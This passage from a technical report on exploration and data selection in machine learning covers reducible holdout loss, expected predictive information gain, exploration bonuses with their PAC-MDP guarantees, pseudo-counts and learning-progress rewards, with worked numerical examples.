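where the data after the semicolon are what the learner has trained on. On the left is the fall in holdout loss from training on the example $(x,y)$. On the right is the fall in the example's own loss from training on the holdout set. Jain and colleagues used an approximate form of this symmetry for small gradient steps.

The last term would require a new model after every update, so Mindermann and colleagues replace it with the loss of a small reference model trained once, on the holdout set alone. The result is the *reducible holdout loss*:

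$$\text{score}(x,y) = L(y|x; D) - L(y|x; H).$$

The reference model's loss plays the same part as the noise floor in Bhaskara and Wang's reward, but it also depends on the target. These invented numbers show how the score treats four labelled photographs:

| Photograph | Current loss | Reference model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong label | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
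| Learnable, but rare in the target | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Common in the target, not yet learned | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With a learned noise floor, the third photograph would count as well worth learning, because more training on such pictures could remove most of the error. The reference model was trained on hardly any such pictures, so its loss on the photograph is high, which makes the score low.

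The approximations are rough. Mindermann and colleagues compared how each version ranked examples with the ranking from the most faithful version they could compute, which retrained five networks after every step. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.75 with a single network in place of the five. It fell to 0.63 when they stopped updating the reference model and to 0.51 when they made it smaller. Some of the disagreement arises because the models had trained on different data. Even so, the score used in practice follows the derivation only loosely, so its successes are better evidence that the method works than that the theory behind it is correct.

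In most of the experiments, the network trained on the tenth of each large batch with the highest reducible holdout loss. On Clothing-1M, which has over a million web photographs with unreliable labels, it reached 69% accuracy after 2 passes through the data, compared with 30 passes for random order. Its final accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for random order, although the reference model's accuracy was only 62%. In a test on CIFAR-10 where a tenth of the labels were random, training on the examples with the highest loss gave a final accuracy of 28%, compared with 85% for random order and 91% for reducible holdout loss.

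These tests provide less evidence about steering a model toward a different target distribution, because the holdout sets came from the same distribution as the training data. The test closest to that case used photographs from 100 classes, 80 of which were rare. Compared with random selection, selecting for high loss picked more photographs from the rare classes, while selecting for reducible holdout loss picked somewhat fewer.

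Later results were mixed. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) trained the language model BERT for a fixed computing time that included choosing data. After 24 hours, the loss on unseen text was 2.16 with reducible holdout loss and 2.10 with ordinary training. They then repeated a 12-hour run without counting selection time, so it actually took about five times as long. In this run, the loss was slightly lower than with ordinary training (2.19 against 2.21), but the average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, was also lower (77.2 against 77.8). The small improvement on the target distribution did not carry over to the tasks. The text was also a less favourable case than Clothing-1M, because BERT saw each passage at most once and so met fewer examples it had already learned.

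Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, remove the reference model. They put a few holdout examples into a language model's prompt and measure how much the loss on a candidate falls. Training then gives more weight to the candidates whose loss falls further. One of their tests aims at a separate target, with training questions on many topics and holdout questions on only one, such as sport. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers closer to the reference answers than those from ordinary training in 79% to 85% of comparisons. Across all their tests, the method won between 46% and 57% of comparisons with the original reducible holdout loss, so the two are about equally good. It added about 1.5% to the training time, compared with 10% for the original. They ran each main experiment only once.

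They warn that an unrepresentative holdout set can harm the model's performance on other data, and that a learner which generates its own data would constantly need new scores. An exploring agent is such a learner. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) applies the idea to choosing among transitions the agent has already stored. This can make better use of past experience, but it does not help the agent choose where to go next.

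### Choosing before the outcome is known

Reducible holdout loss needs the label of an example to score it, and an agent choosing an action does not yet know what will happen. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, deal with the same difficulty in *active learning*, where a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Their score for an unlabelled input $x$ is the *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG:

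$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_* \sim \mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(y_*|x_*) - H(y_*|x_*, x, y)\big].$$

Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) is the average amount by which learning the label $y$ of a candidate input $x$ would reduce the model's uncertainty about the label $y_*$ of an input $x_*$ drawn from the target distribution. The average is taken over draws of $x_*$ and over the possible values of $y$, weighted by the model's own probabilities. The learner needs inputs from the target distribution but no labels for them.

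Suppose the target question has two equally likely answers. Behind one door is a witness who is right 90% of the time, and behind another is a ten-bit serial number unrelated to the question. An agent would gain 10 bits of information from the serial number and 0.53 bits from the witness, so an agent rewarded for information gain would choose the serial number. An agent that follows expected predictive information gain (EPIG) would choose the witness, because the serial number's EPIG is zero.

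Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the learner estimates an unknown smooth curve from noisy measurements, and the target is the part of the curve between 0 and 1. The learner measures the curve at $M$ points that are far from the target and from each other. As $M$ grows, each measurement adds about half a bit of information about the curve, so the total grows without limit, while the information about the target shrinks to zero. This is the active-learning counterpart of Mittal and Gupta's two-parameter model, with an ideal Bayesian learner.

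The mismatch was worst when the learner had many examples to choose from. On an artificial classification problem with 100,000 unlabelled points, a learner that maximised information about its parameters did much worse than one that chose points at random, because it kept requesting labels for extreme points. EPIG had its clearest advantage in another test, where the target consisted only of handwritten 1s and 7s but the unlabelled images included all ten digits.

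EPIG's weakness is that it depends on the model's own probabilities. If the model assigns all its probability to a wrong answer, it has no uncertainty for an observation to reduce, so every input has an EPIG of zero. A labelled panel would reveal the error, because its score depends on the true answers. EPIG is therefore suited to choosing the next observation, and the panel to checking whether it helped.

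*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces EPIG to a measure that David MacKay proposed in 1992. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) applies EPIG to estimating the effects of treatments. *When, Where, How* (2026) uses it with a pretrained tabular model whose weights stay fixed. That model takes labelled examples as part of its input, so the learner can try out each possible label by adding it to the input and predicting again.

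### When the target is unknown

Even EPIG needs examples of target inputs, which a robot in an unfamiliar building may not have. Bickford Smith and colleagues used the whole collection of unlabelled images as a substitute for the target. EPIG still did well in all three tests with handwritten digits, including the one where only the 1s and 7s mattered. But their collection was fixed before learning began and contained the target images. If an agent uses its own training stream as the substitute, its choices change the substitute as well as the data it learns from.

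An agent could instead set aside some of its early transitions as a panel and never train on them. The rewards would cancel again, and Mittal and Gupta's guarantee would hold for the situations in the panel. But if the agent has only been in the first room, the panel covers only that room. Adding transitions from later rooms would make the panel more representative, but it would again change the data used to measure progress.

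Partial knowledge of the target can also help. *REDUCR* (2023) adapts reducible holdout loss to cases where the designers know which classes matter but not how common each will be. It uses a separate reference model for each class and prioritizes the class on which the model being trained is doing worst.

Researchers who know nothing about the target can let an agent explore and then test what its model is useful for. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 intrinsic rewards in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. Their agents were versions of DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. Each agent explored without external reward for a million steps in simulated control tasks, or for 5 million in the survival game Craftax. Keller and colleagues then trained a new policy for an external task inside the agent's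 world model and measured the return.

Two of the 24 rewards are based on progress. γ-Progress, from Kim and colleagues, compares the current model with a slowly moving average of past parameters. The other reward is for increases in the agent's estimated control over its surroundings.

Rewards in the "curiosity" family did best overall, but this is weak evidence for learning progress. The family has nine members, including prediction error, disagreement among several models and random network distillation, and Keller and colleagues do not single out γ-Progress as one of the leaders. In Craftax, plain prediction error worked very well before any practice on the task. After 500,000 steps of practice, the best reward was Never Give Up, which combines novelty within an episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime. It led to a score of 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from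 scratch.

Exploring first with Proto-RL, which rewards visits to rarely seen states, produced an average gain over nine settings equal to 25.8% of the return of an agent trained directly on the task. The gain was 23.8% for Never Give Up, 19.8% for model disagreement and 17.7% for prediction error. Seeking variety therefore seems to work at least as well as seeking error when the later task is unknown. But the ranking changed with the environment and the type of world model, so none of these rewards is a safe choice everywhere.

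The experiments were also a poor test of progress's supposed advantage over prediction error. Keller and colleagues used standard environments without an added noisy TV, so there was little unlearnable noise to distract an agent rewarded for prediction error. Their agents also computed the intrinsic rewards on transitions imagined by the world model, which can be wrong. γ-Progress therefore measured whether the newer predictor matched these imagined transitions better than the older one did.

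Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, did include random environments, but they didn't test a progress reward. They let Dreamer agents explore small grid worlds and then tested them on new layouts with an external reward. Novelty and information gain worked best in deterministic worlds. In random ones, *empowerment*, a reward for control over what happens next, worked better. The agent rewarded for information gain got stuck watching randomly moving walls because its reward was actually the change in its estimate of the current state after each observation. A wall that moves at random changes that estimate every time, however well the agent has learned the rules. A true information gain reward would have faded as the agent learned how the walls move.

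## Whether maximising the reward gives a good policy

If an agent's reward were the exact fall in its expected loss on the target distribution, the undiscounted rewards would add up to the total fall in that loss, so the policy with the highest return would also end with the best model. Most reinforcement learners discount later rewards, so they don't maximise this total. They also estimate an action's value from its past rewards, which works poorly when the reward shrinks as the agent learns.

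### Discounting and slow progress

A discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ for every step the agent waits for it. Suppose an agent has to choose between two paths. Path A cuts the target loss by 0.4 at once and then stalls. Path B gains nothing for five steps and then cuts the loss by 0.9.

| Discount factor | Return on path A | Return on path B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
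| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

With a discount factor of 0.8, the agent takes path A, and its final loss is 0.5 higher than on path B. Above about 0.85, it prefers path B. With 0.99, a common setting, it would still choose path B if the plateau lasted 80 steps, but not 81.

Regrouping the terms shows what a discounting agent is really maximising. If $L_t$ is the target loss after $t$ updates, then

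$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}(L_{t-1} - L_t) = L_0 - \Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1} L_t + \gamma^{T-1} L_T\Big].$$

The bracketed expression is a weighted average of the losses during learning, with weights that add up to 1. Without discounting, all the weight is on the final loss. With a discount factor of 0.8, the losses after each of the first five updates get 67% of the weight. This discounted objective is sensible for an agent that has to use its model while still learning, but not for one that explores first and uses the model afterwards.

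Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, give discounting another interpretation, in which an agent with a factor of 0.8 plans as if it had a one in five chance of being removed from the environment at every step. They use discounting because the total reward can otherwise be infinite. Even with a single coin of unknown bias, the information the agent can expect from $T$ tosses grows without limit, as the logarithm of $T$.

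Path B could be the plateau at the speech station, or a skill that needs groundwork, such as copying three patterns before thirteen.

### A reward that disappears once collected

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that an action in a given state has the same average reward whenever the agent takes it, so the agent can estimate that average by trying the action many times. Learning progress breaks this assumption because it depends on everything the model has already trained on. In the radio example, each visit to the jingle station yields half as much reward as the one before. Training on other stations also changes the reward if the model's predictions for different stations share weights.

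Past rewards therefore overstate how much is left to learn from a source the agent has nearly learned. They are also little help in predicting a breakthrough, because it happens only once. An agent that waits through path B receives the 0.9 once and can't go back to practise the wait, because the model has already learned what was there. It can only apply what it learned about waiting to other sources, if it can recognise that they are similar.

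In principle, a simple way to make the reward stationary again is to treat the learner as part of the state. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of formalism, where each *hyper-state* combines the state of the environment with the agent's beliefs about how the environment works. The same hyper-state always has the same expected progress, but the agent hardly ever returns to one because each observation changes its beliefs. For a neural network, the hyper-state would include every weight and the optimiser's memory of past gradients.

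Sun and colleagues show what can happen when an agent ignores the problem. Their test world has two clusters of five states, joined by a corridor of 50 states. Inside the clusters, actions lead to random states with probabilities the agent has to learn. In the corridor, actions always move the agent one step. The agent starts in one cluster and has no external reward.

One agent used information gain as the reward for Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's future reward. It never left the first cluster. After a few attempts it could learn nothing more from the corridor, so it valued entering the corridor well below staying, even though the other cluster was still unexplored. An agent that moved at random also had trouble crossing the corridor.

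Sun and colleagues had more success with an agent that replanned at every step. It calculated how much information it could currently expect from each action, treated those amounts as fixed rewards, and worked out the best route. This agent travelled back and forth between the clusters and learned fastest, particularly early on. An agent that took the action with the highest immediate expected gain also crossed the corridor, but it learned more slowly. These results come from a typical run of 4,000 steps in a world built to demonstrate the failure, so they don't show how common it is.

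The planning agent's beliefs were a table of counts, from which it could calculate the expected gain of an action it had never tried. A network trained on prediction gain has to measure its gains, so it can't forecast them in this way.

### Bonuses that shrink too quickly

The agents in the corridor were rewarded only for learning. When there is also an external reward, learning progress is usually added to it as a bonus, and the question is whether the agent ends up with a good policy for the external task. One standard of success is *PAC-MDP* optimality. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and an MDP, or Markov decision process, is an environment where the next state depends only on the current state and action.) An algorithm meets this standard if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible external return on all but a number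 of steps that grows at most polynomially with the number of states and actions, the planning horizon, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, proved that some bonuses are too small to meet this standard. Let $N$ be the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state. If the bonus is always at most $\beta/N^p$, for a constant $\beta$ and any $p$ above 1/2, then there is an environment in which the agent has more than a 15% chance of staying suboptimal forever.

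Their proof uses a choice between two levers. One pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. The other always pays a known amount slightly below 3/4. The random lever is better, but an agent that has had bad luck with it will underestimate it, and the bonus has to make up the difference. The typical error of the average payoff shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a bonus that shrinks faster eventually becomes too small:

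| Pulls of the random lever | Typical error of its average | Bonus of $1/N$ | Bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.217 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.043 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

Once bad luck pushes the estimate plus the bonus below the fixed payoff, the agent switches levers. It then learns nothing more about the random lever, so the estimate and the bonus stop changing and the agent never switches back. A larger $\beta$ only delays when this can happen. The same construction works when the agent knows all the rewards but not the transition probabilities, so the result also applies to learning a dynamics model.

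Prediction gain is one of these small bonuses. Take a table that estimates how often each state occurs, and suppose the agent has been in one state on 10 of its first 100 steps. One more visit raises the estimate from 10/100 to 11/101, and the prediction gain is

$$\log\frac{11/101}{10/100} = 0.085 \text{ nats},$$

which is less than $1/N = 0.1$. A bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ would be 0.316. Bellemare and colleagues proved that prediction gain, which is never smaller than information gain, also has an upper limit:

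$$\text{information gain} \;\le\; \text{prediction gain} \;\le\; 1/\hat N,$$

where $\hat N$ is a *pseudo-count*, explained below, which equals the true number of visits for a simple table. They combined this with Kolter and Ng's theorem and concluded that bonuses proportional to the immediate prediction gain or information gain produce too little exploration for a near-optimality guarantee.

This argument uses a density model, which predicts which states occur, while most of the agents in this report learn what follows an action. The conclusion also holds for a table of transitions. Sun and colleagues proved that the expected information gain from trying an action is less than $(S-1)/(2n)$ nats, where $S$ is the number of states and $n$ is the number of tries plus the counts built into the agent's initial beliefs. This bound also shrinks like $1/N$.

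A reward for true progress shrinks even faster. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes and the agent has seen each of them five times. The same-sample gain on the next try is 0.087 nats. But the estimate's reducible error after $N$ tries is about $1/(2N)$, or 0.05 nats here, and the next try lowers it by about 0.005. True progress therefore falls off like $1/N^2$. Removing the same-sample bias makes the reward a better measure of learning, but it also weakens the incentive to keep exploring.

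### How damaging the negative result is

Kolter and Ng describe their two-lever environment as fairly extreme. For a bonus of $\beta/N$, their proof guarantees a loss of $3/(64\beta)$ per pull. With $\beta = 1$, that is 0.047 out of an average payoff of 0.75, and the loss shrinks as $\beta$ grows.

Kolter and Ng also prove that an agent that adds $2H^2/(1+N)$ to the external reward, where $H$ is the planning horizon, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best *Bayesian* policy on all but polynomially many steps. The Bayesian policy maximises expected return given the agent's current beliefs. It isn't PAC-MDP optimal either, because it stops exploring when the information is unlikely to gain more reward within the horizon than exploring gives up. An agent can therefore fail the PAC-MDP standard because it doesn't spend a long time ruling out an unlikely mistake. In a small test with five states,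 an agent whose bonus shrank like $1/N$ collected more reward than one whose bonus shrank like $1/\sqrt N$, after Kolter and Ng had tuned both.

The theorem also depends on the external reward, because it shows that a known payoff can outweigh a shrinking bonus. An agent that explores only to improve its model has no such payoff. However small its progress on the random lever becomes, it is still greater than its progress on the fixed lever, which is zero. For that agent, the relative size of the rewards matters, not how quickly they all shrink.

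Where the external return is the goal, the bonus is easy to repair. A pseudo-count is the number of visits that would explain how much a density model's probability for a state rises after one more visit. If $\rho$ is the probability before and $\rho'$ the probability after, then

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

For the state above, with $\rho = 10/100$ and $\rho' = 11/101$, this gives exactly 10. When the density model generalises, a state the agent has never seen can have a pseudo-count above zero because it resembles states the agent has seen. The bonus is $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$, apart from a weight and a small constant that prevents division by zero. The agent computes the bonus from the same two probabilities as prediction gain, but the bonus shrinks more slowly, at the rate that the guarantees for tables require.

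In the Atari game Freeway, Bellemare and colleagues found that pseudo-counts start near zero for a new event and grow in proportion to real counts on average, although they stay much lower. In Montezuma's Revenge, where most agents at the time scored close to zero, an agent with a bonus based on these pseudo-counts learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames. This result is stronger evidence for counting visits than for rewarding progress. A density model treats every unfamiliar image as novel, so a noisy TV that never repeats an image could keep the pseudo-count low.

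### A guarantee for learning progress

*Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (Lopes, Lang and colleagues, 2012) avoids the problem in another way. It starts from R-MAX, an algorithm that treats an action in a state as unknown until the agent has tried it $m$ times. Until then, the agent plans as if the action earned the largest possible reward. R-MAX is PAC-MDP optimal, but the theory requires a very large $m$, which can exceed a million for a world with ten states and five actions.

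Their version replaces the count with an estimate of progress, $\zeta$:

$$\text{reward}(s,a) = \begin{cases} R(s,a) & \text{if } \zeta(s,a) < m \\ R_{\max} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The incentive to explore stays at its maximum until progress drops below the threshold, then switches off, so Kolter and Ng's theorem about shrinking bonuses does not apply. To estimate $\zeta$, the agent compares two models of the same action, one trained on all the outcomes and one trained without the last $k$. It scores them by cross-validation, predicting each recorded outcome with a model trained on the others. It then adds a safety margin based on how much the individual losses vary.

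Lopes and colleagues prove that, for some threshold, this algorithm is PAC-MDP optimal in an environment with finitely many states and actions and fixed dynamics, where each state-action pair has its own table entry. The proof depends on this table. With $K$ possible outcomes, the error left to remove after $N$ tries is about $(K-1)/(2N)$, and the next try removes about $(K-1)/(2N^2)$. The remaining error is therefore about $N$ times the latest drop, whatever the action, so little progress after many tries means little is left to learn. The same rule would mark the speech at the speech station as known after a few visits, even though the loss there stays flat for fifty visits and then falls.

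The proof also has a gap, because it shows that the model is accurate once progress is below the threshold but not that progress ever gets there. The safety margin, as Lopes and colleagues define it, does not shrink with more data. If an action has one outcome with probability 0.9 and another with 0.1, the losses have a standard deviation of 0.66 nats however many times the agent tries it. A strict threshold would then leave this action permanently marked as unknown, and the agent would keep assigning it the maximum reward, making it a noisy TV. Dividing the variance by the number of tries, the usual formula for the variance of an average, would close the gap.

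They also tried progress as an ordinary bonus, $\beta/(1 + 1/\sqrt{\zeta})$, though the proof covers only the version that uses progress as a switch. Apart from the margin, $\zeta$ shrinks like $1/N^2$, so the bonus is roughly $\beta/(1+N)$, the form of Kolter and Ng's Bayesian bonus.

The experiments used a grid of 25 states, some of them noisy, with an external reward at a goal. When R-MAX and the Bayesian bonus had correct prior information, the two progress methods also found the best policy but needed moderately more steps. When the prior information was wrong, only the progress methods found the best policy. In the last test, the effects of actions in one state on the best route changed after 900 steps. The count-based methods did not respond because they had already made enough visits, while the progress methods detected the change and explored again. This is the best evidence for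 measuring progress instead of counting visits, although it comes from one small world with 20 runs per method.

### When the largest next gain is a good choice

Planning several steps ahead takes a lot of computation, so many of the systems in earlier sections pick the task with the highest current progress. This greedy strategy is optimal if the tasks are independent, each visit takes the same time, the agent can switch freely, and each task yields less on every further visit. Every gain the agent takes is then at least as large as any it leaves for later, so no other order does better. The radio with steady learning meets these conditions, so no other way of dividing the 20 visits could leave less than the 1.44 bits that remained under the greedy strategy.

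A weaker guarantee covers choices that overlap, such as two nearly identical training examples. A measure of value is *submodular* if adding an item to a small collection helps at least as much as adding it to a larger one that contains the small one. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, describe a classic theorem. If the measure is submodular and never falls when the collection grows, greedy selection achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best value possible with the same number of items.

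Groundwork is the opposite of submodular because it makes later data more useful. For example, a learner that can separate words learns more from the next hour of speech. Lopes and Montesano warn that in some problems that aren't submodular, greedy choice can be exponentially bad, and worse than choosing at random. The theorem also applies to sets, which have no order, but the order of the data can affect what an online learner ends up knowing.

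Even an ideal Bayesian learner faces such cases when the reward is progress on a target. Suppose the target is a one-digit door code, equal to the last digit of the sum of two random digits, each written on a separate note. The agent learns nothing about the code from either note alone, so its expected gain on the target from reading just one is zero. From both together it learns the code, a gain of 3.3 bits. An agent that considers only its next gain on the target has no reason to read the first note. An agent rewarded for any information about its environment would read both, but it would also read a ten-bit serial number unrelated to the code.

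Physical movement adds another difficulty, because a robot has to cross the corridor before it can learn anything on the other side, and it learns nothing while crossing. Lopes and Montesano note that exploration along paths is not submodular in general.

### Bayesian agents that plan for information

Sun and colleagues worked out the ideal policy for an agent that wants to learn as much as possible about its environment. The agent starts with a probability for every way the environment might work and updates these beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. The value of an action $a$ after a history $h$, with $\tau$ actions left, is

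$$q^{\tau}(h,a) = g(a \mid h) + \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\max_{a'} q^{\tau-1}(hao, a')\big],$$

where $g(a \mid h)$ is the information the agent expects from the action itself and $o$ is the observation that follows. The second term is the information it can expect afterwards, from the new situation and with the new beliefs. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value maximises the total information it can expect over its life. It will cross a corridor, or read the first of two notes to understand the second, whenever the later gains are worth the steps.

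This works because the separate information gains add up to the total information when averaged over everything the agent considers possible, though not in every case. With the coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, the agent gains 0.53 bits from a first head. If the next toss is a tail, its beliefs return to even odds, and that change counts as another 0.74 bits. The agent has then collected 1.27 bits of reward but knows no more than it did at the start. It can therefore rely on the expected sum of gains for planning, but it can't use the rewards it has already collected as a record of what it knows.

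The exact calculation is feasible only for the smallest problems. With five actions and five possible observations, looking ten steps ahead means considering about 95 trillion sequences. Houthooft and colleagues describe the usual compromise of giving a reinforcement learner each step's information gain as a reward and letting it approximate the planning. For tabular models, Sun and colleagues prove that the shortcut from the corridor experiment, replanning as if beliefs were fixed, approaches the ideal values as the counts grow, if every state remains reachable from every other. But this shortcut is least reliable at the beginning, when most of the information has yet to be gained.

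The theoretical extreme of this approach is an agent that considers every computable environment. Laurent Orseau and colleagues introduced an *information-seeking* version in 2013, and Orseau had earlier described an *entropy-seeking* one, whose reward is essentially surprisal. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both are asymptotically optimal if the environment is deterministic and computable, meaning that they eventually gather knowledge as well as any agent could. The results set no limit on how long this may take. In a random environment, noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that knowledge-seeking agents have an easier task than ordinary ones because they don't have to weigh exploration against external reward.

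### Where neural networks break the assumptions

Linke and colleagues use information gain as their standard for good exploration, but they say it is optimal in a stationary setting and tie its calculation to exact Bayesian learners. A neural network trained by gradient descent has no explicit beliefs, and because its weights are shared, the accuracy of a particular prediction can't be determined from a count of visits. Its progress can stall and resume, so the latest drop in error doesn't show how much error remains. Forgetting can also make an old source worth visiting again, which never happens for a table with fixed dynamics.

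Another assumption is that the truth is among the possibilities the learner considers. Suppose the coin from the last example is actually fair, but the learner still believes that it favours one side 90% of the time. Its beliefs swing towards heads after a run of heads and back again after a run of tails. Every swing produces information gain, and although the swings become rarer, the total has no limit. If the coin really did favour one side 90% of the time, the expected total could never exceed 1 bit. A network too simple for its environment has a similar problem, so it can keep receiving reward for noise even when the reward is information gain.

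Recent theory goes beyond tables but keeps the Bayesian learner. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, a 2023 paper, treats general Bayesian models of continuous systems. Its analysis shows that the information gained in round $N$ is at most the average over the rounds so far, so the gain per round vanishes if the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Caron and colleagues prove that the information-gain bonus fades to zero once the agent's beliefs settle on the truth, and that the combined return then approaches the external return alone. For one family of smooth functions, the guaranteed rate is

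$$n^{-1/(2 + d/\alpha)},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $d$ the number of input dimensions and $\alpha$ the smoothness of the dynamics. With four dimensions and $\alpha = 2$, reducing the bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. With ten dimensions it takes 10 million times as much.

A fading bonus is desirable because a permanent one would distort the agent's policy for the external task. But Kolter and Ng's two-lever example shows that a bonus can fade before the agent has found the best policy. Caron and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the agent's beliefs converge to the truth. An agent that never enters the second room collects no data there, and the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will enter it.

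For networks, Caron and colleagues suggest training several models and rewarding actions on which their predictions disagree. The expected information gain is then the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. If one model gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the gain is 0.53 bits, the same as for the Bayesian learner with the two-sided coin. If both give 0.5, the gain is zero, so noise that both models have learned gives no reward. The agent can calculate the expected gain before it acts, so it can use it to plan. But models that share an architecture and a training stream can also make the same mistake. If all of them confidently predict that the second room looks like the first, the expected gain is zero and the planner has no reason to open the door.
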